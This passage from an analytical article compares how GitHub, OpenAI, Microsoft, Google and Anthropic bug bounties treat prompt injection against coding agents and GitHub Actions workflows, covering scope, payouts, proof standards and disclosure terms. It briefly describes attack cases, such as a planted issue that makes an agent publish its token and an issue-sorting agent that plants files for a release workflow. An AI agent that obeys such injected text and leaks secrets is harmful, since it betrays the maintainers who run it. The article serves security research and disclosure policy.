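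Copilot's coding agent works on issues that people assign to it. GitHub doesn't pay a bounty just because a stranger's issue steers the agent within the repository where it is working. To qualify, the finder has to show that the agent reached a repository, secret or network resource outside that repository, or that its changes skipped a required review.

This distinction can be hard to apply. In GitLost, a private file leaked into another repository, but the operator had given the agent access to both. The leak would not qualify under GitHub's rule for its MCP server, which lets an AI agent use GitHub with the user's own credentials. Under that rule, GitHub accepts a leak only if the server returns data that the user's token shouldn't reach.

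GitHub's general reasoning, given in a post of 15 May 2026, is that users who choose to feed untrusted content to an AI tool have decided to trust it. This is fair when someone asks an assistant to examine a suspicious file. It is less convincing for an agentic workflow, where the maintainer agreed to have issues sorted but never saw the issue that carried the attack.

OpenAI opened a bounty for safety problems on 25 March 2026, alongside its older security bounty. According to OpenAI (2026), prompt injection is eligible when an outsider's text reliably hijacks a victim's agent and makes it do something harmful or leak the user's sensitive data. Jailbreaks, in which users get a model to bypass its restrictions, are not eligible.

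Microsoft's bounty rules of 7 April 2026 exclude prompt injection that has no security impact on anyone but the attacker. They cover the consumer Copilot assistant, not GitHub's coding agent. In October 2025, Google launched a bounty programme for its AI products with rewards of up to $20,000, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Prompt injection and jailbreaks don't qualify on their own, but an attack that makes a product take an unauthorised action or leak a user's data can.

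Anthropic's rules of 7 May 2026 don't mention prompt injection by name. Anthropic excludes problems with the content of a model's responses, such as jailbreaks and hallucinations. However, TechRadar's *Claude can be tricked into sending your private company data to hackers* reports that Anthropic now accepts reports of data theft through prompt injection. A prompt injection that leaks a key should therefore qualify.

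### Actions, examples and documentation

Google's open-source programme has the written rules best suited to configuration flaws. The September 2025 rules covered flaws in the GitHub Actions configuration of Google's own repositories and placed them in the best-paid category, supply chain compromises. They also covered bad defaults and insecure code examples in documentation, at lower rates.

Anthropic's security policy for claude-code-action directs people who find flaws to the company's bug bounty programme. But Anthropic treats "GitHub Action vulnerabilities" in its repositories as "non-core" unless they affect something more important. The phrase could refer to flaws in the actions Anthropic publishes, in the workflows it runs, or both.

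OpenAI's safety bounty includes Codex and connectors to other services, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention codex-action or example workflows, so a finder would have to ask OpenAI whether the bounty covers them.

Microsoft's bug bounties exclude Copilot documentation and samples, flaws caused by a user's configuration, and flaws in applications that users create. For a hacking event in February and March 2026, Microsoft also excluded user-created agents with an insecure design.

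As of October 2026, GitHub's bug bounty does not pay for attacks that move between steps of a single Actions job, because GitHub assumes that any step able to run code in a job can already read that job's token and secrets. An attack that reaches another job's secrets can qualify. In the Cline attack, an agent that sorted issues could plant files for a separate release workflow, so under these rules Khan might have been able to claim a bounty from GitHub as well as report the flaw to Cline.

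Several vendors pay little or nothing for reports that they address by changing the documentation. Anthropic may award $100 for a report that leads it to document a risk. Since May 2026, GitHub has given merchandise instead of cash when a report shows no significant security impact but still leads to a change in code or documentation. At its 2026 event, Microsoft excluded flaws that it addressed only in documentation. These rules affect configuration flaws more than most, because a vendor can often respond to them with a warning. Vendors choose the repair, so they can pay less by choosing a warning, which is the weaker repair.

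| Programme and date of rules | Covers | Excludes | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 7 May 2026 | Its products and repositories; GitHub Actions flaws usually as "non-core" | Jailbreaks and other model output | $100 for documentation changes; the policy text gives no general range |
| Google open source, September 2025 (partly or wholly paused in October 2026) | Workflow settings in Google's repositories, bad defaults, insecure examples | Other people's insecure configuration of Google's software | $101 to $31,337 |
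| Google AI products, October 2025 | Unauthorised actions and data leaks | Prompt injection and jailbreaks by themselves | Up to $20,000 |
| GitHub, Copilot rules of November 2026 | Prompt injection with a concrete security impact | Steering the agent within its own repository; flaws in users' repositories | $250 to $10,000; $1,000 to $30,000 or more for invited researchers |
| Microsoft Copilot, 7 April 2026 | Prompt injection that harms other users | User configuration, user-created applications, samples | $250 to $30,000 |
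| OpenAI safety, 25 March 2026 | Harmful actions and leaks caused by an outsider's text | Jailbreaks | Up to $7,500 |

### How much proof a finder needs

OpenAI pays for a prompt injection attack only if it works at least half the time. This rules out flukes, but it is a poor measure of danger on a public repository, where an attacker whose first issue fails can open another. An attack that works one time in ten wouldn't qualify, but a maintainer should still worry about it, because 20 issues would give the attacker an 88% chance of at least one success if the attempts are independent.

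A few test runs aren't enough to show whether an attack meets the threshold either. If the true success rate is 60%, a finder who tries the attack five times has about a one-in-three chance of seeing it work twice or less.

Anthropic and GitHub set no minimum success rate for an attack, but they require a working demonstration. GitHub considers a report incomplete if it says that a flaw "could lead to" harm without showing that it does. Microsoft wants the attack to work on the latest version. Most of the 496 flaws that Wang and colleagues confirmed by reading files would not meet these requirements until somebody ran the attack.

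The finder should test in a private copy of the workflow, because GitHub's *Rules of Engagement* forbid testing in repositories the finder doesn't own.

### One workflow in two repositories

Suppose anyone can start a workflow's agent by opening an issue, and the agent's token can change the project's code. A finder uses a private copy to show that an issue can make the agent publish the token.

If the workflow runs in one of Google's repositories, it falls under the supply chain category. At September 2025 rates, Google would typically pay $1,337 to $13,337 for a flaw in a standard project and up to $31,337 for one in a flagship project.

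Suppose a volunteer copied the same file from an example Google published. Google excludes flaws whose root cause is the way other people configured or integrated its software. GitHub's *Ineligible submissions*, as of May 2026, directs finders to the repository's owner, who most likely has no money for bounties. The finder earns nothing for reporting the same attack, even if the volunteer's project has more users than Google's.

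The finder could still trace the file back to Google's example and report the flaw there. Google offered between $101 and $3,133.70 for an insecure example in a standard project. It typically pays once per root cause, so the 100 or more workflows that used its flawed issue-sorting example, or a close variant, would have earned a single reward. That is a good incentive to find the original mistake, but nobody is paid to tell the owners of the copies.

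Vendors have sound reasons for this gap. Google notes that it can't authorise research on other people's systems. It can't edit their files either. GitHub hosts more than 600 million repositories, so an offer to pay for mistakes in all of them would be open-ended.

A vendor can, however, pay for flaws in outside software that it uses. Microsoft did so in December 2025, when its bug bounty began covering all its online services by default, including those that rely on third-party and open-source components, according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft broadens bug bounty scope to include any vulnerability affecting its services* (2025). This could bring money to people who find flaws in volunteer projects that Microsoft depends on, but it doesn't help a project that merely uses a Microsoft product.

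A few programmes cover more than one vendor's products. 0DIN's *Program Scope* lists rewards of $1,000 to $5,000 for prompt injection that makes an AI application disclose data it shouldn't. The programme also covers agents, but it focuses mainly on applications, and a flaw in one volunteer's workflow file would be an unusual submission.

### Payment and severity

Very few awards for agent flaws have been published. The clearest are Guan's three for Comment and Control: $100 from Anthropic, $1,337 from Google and $500 from GitHub. Anthropic, which paid the least, rated the severity 9.4 out of 10, the only severity score known for the three.

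The scope rules are a likely explanation. A severity score estimates possible harm, but Anthropic's payment also depends on which asset is at risk and how the company responds. Under its May 2026 rules, Anthropic treats most GitHub Actions flaws as non-core and awards $100 for a report that leads to a documentation change. It responded to Guan's report partly by adding documentation. However, Anthropic paid him six months before those rules, so this explanation is only an inference.

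GitHub's $500 payment was below the $617 minimum for a "low" severity flaw in its *Rewards Structure*, the table it used until July 2026. The same table set a minimum of $10,000 for using a workflow's token to read sensitive private content in another repository. GitHub had called the Copilot leak a known limitation, so the $500 may have been a gesture of thanks. Google's $1,337 payment equals its minimum for a supply chain compromise in a standard project, but this may be a coincidence, because the number is an old hacker joke that recurs throughout Google's reward table.

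These sums look small beside the usual awards. Microsoft paid more than $20 million for 2,531 reports in the year to June 2026, or about $7,900 each, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million as Researcher Participation Surges*. But three awards to one researcher are weak evidence about agent flaws in general, especially since Guan chose to publish them and low payments attract more attention. Google had paid more than $430,000 for flaws in its AI products by October 2025, so some finders have earned more.

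### Machine-written reports

The main argument for rewards is that they get people to examine configurations, which most maintainers ignore. Guan, Daelman, and Wang and colleagues all used vendors' programmes to report flaws in agentic workflows. Money probably wasn't their only motive, since security companies and academics also gain from publishing, but an independent researcher needs some reason to spend several days on someone else's configuration.

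Flaws in workflow files are also unusually easy to report in bulk, because the files are public and similar, and a program can search thousands of them in a day. If a vendor paid for every flawed file, it would invite hundreds of nearly identical reports, many written by AI. Vendors limit their spending by paying only for the first report of a flaw, but someone still has to read the duplicates.

Several programmes became stricter in 2026 because of such reports. curl stopped paying in January. In March, Google began requiring stronger proof for some tiers of its open-source programme, such as a merged patch or a reproduction in OSS-Fuzz, its automated testing service. CSO Online (2026) reported this as a ban on AI-generated submissions, but the Google statement it quotes only sets a standard of proof. OSS-Fuzz tests running code, so it is of little use for a workflow flaw. Where the stricter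 rule applies, the finder of such a flaw would probably have to get the maintainers to accept a patch first.

The Internet Bug Bounty, which paid for reports of flaws in widely used open-source software, also stopped taking new submissions in March. Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* attributes this to an overwhelming number of AI-generated reports. Volunteer projects lost one of their few sources of reward money.

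GitHub kept its programme open but cut its public rates for reports made from 27 July. It now pays $250 for a low-severity flaw and $10,000 for a critical one (GitHub, 2026). Each new rate is at most half the minimum of the old range. Researchers with a good record can join an invitation-only tier that pays three to four times as much. Someone who finds only minor flaws would need seven valid reports to qualify. GitHub also limits newcomers to four submissions until they have established a record.

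Google went further at the start of October and stopped accepting product vulnerabilities through its open-source programme, according to *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026) and *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* (Keverenge, 2026). *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* (Poireault, 2026) instead describes a pause of the whole programme. The pause is due to last until the end of the year, with an update in early 2027, according to BriefTea's *Google paused bug bounty program until year-end due to overwhelming AI reports*.

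If only product vulnerabilities are on hold, Google may still pay for a flaw in its own workflows. But it would no longer pay for reports of bad defaults and insecure examples, which other people copy, because these belong to the product category.

Requiring a working demonstration seems better than pausing the programme, because someone with a real flaw can still meet the requirement. Programmes also don't have to shrink when reports increase. Microsoft's total payments rose from $17 million to more than $20 million over a year in which AI drove a sharp increase in reports.

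### What the terms allow finders to publish

All three vendors paid Guan without issuing an advisory. Although this raises the suspicion that bounties buy silence, GitHub's written terms say that finders are free to publish and that it "will not limit what you write". GitHub does ask them to wait until a fix is public. Its rules mention CVE IDs only for GitHub Enterprise Server, the version customers install themselves, so a paid report about Copilot or Actions need not lead to a CVE ID.

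Anthropic also supports publication, but in its May 2026 rules it asks finders not to reveal even the existence of a flaw to the public or a third party until it has confirmed in writing. The policy sets no deadline for that confirmation. A finder who discovers a mistake in one of Anthropic's example workflows would therefore have to wait before warning the people who copied it. Anthropic promises never to restrict finders from reporting similar flaws to other companies, so an investigation across several vendors, like Guan's, remains possible.

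Finders who decline the money are still bound by these terms, because Anthropic has closed its separate disclosure programme and now directs all reports to its bug bounty.

Some bounties require secrecy. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, which opened for applications in April 2026, put all prompts, findings and communications under a non-disclosure agreement. It offered $25,000 for a jailbreak that gets a model to answer questions about biological risks. Publishing such a jailbreak could do harm. Similar secrecy would be hard to justify for a workflow flaw, because operators may need the details to protect themselves.

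GitHub's and Anthropic's terms don't prevent the companies themselves from warning users. Either company could promise to publish an advisory whenever it pays a bounty for a flaw that operators have to act on.
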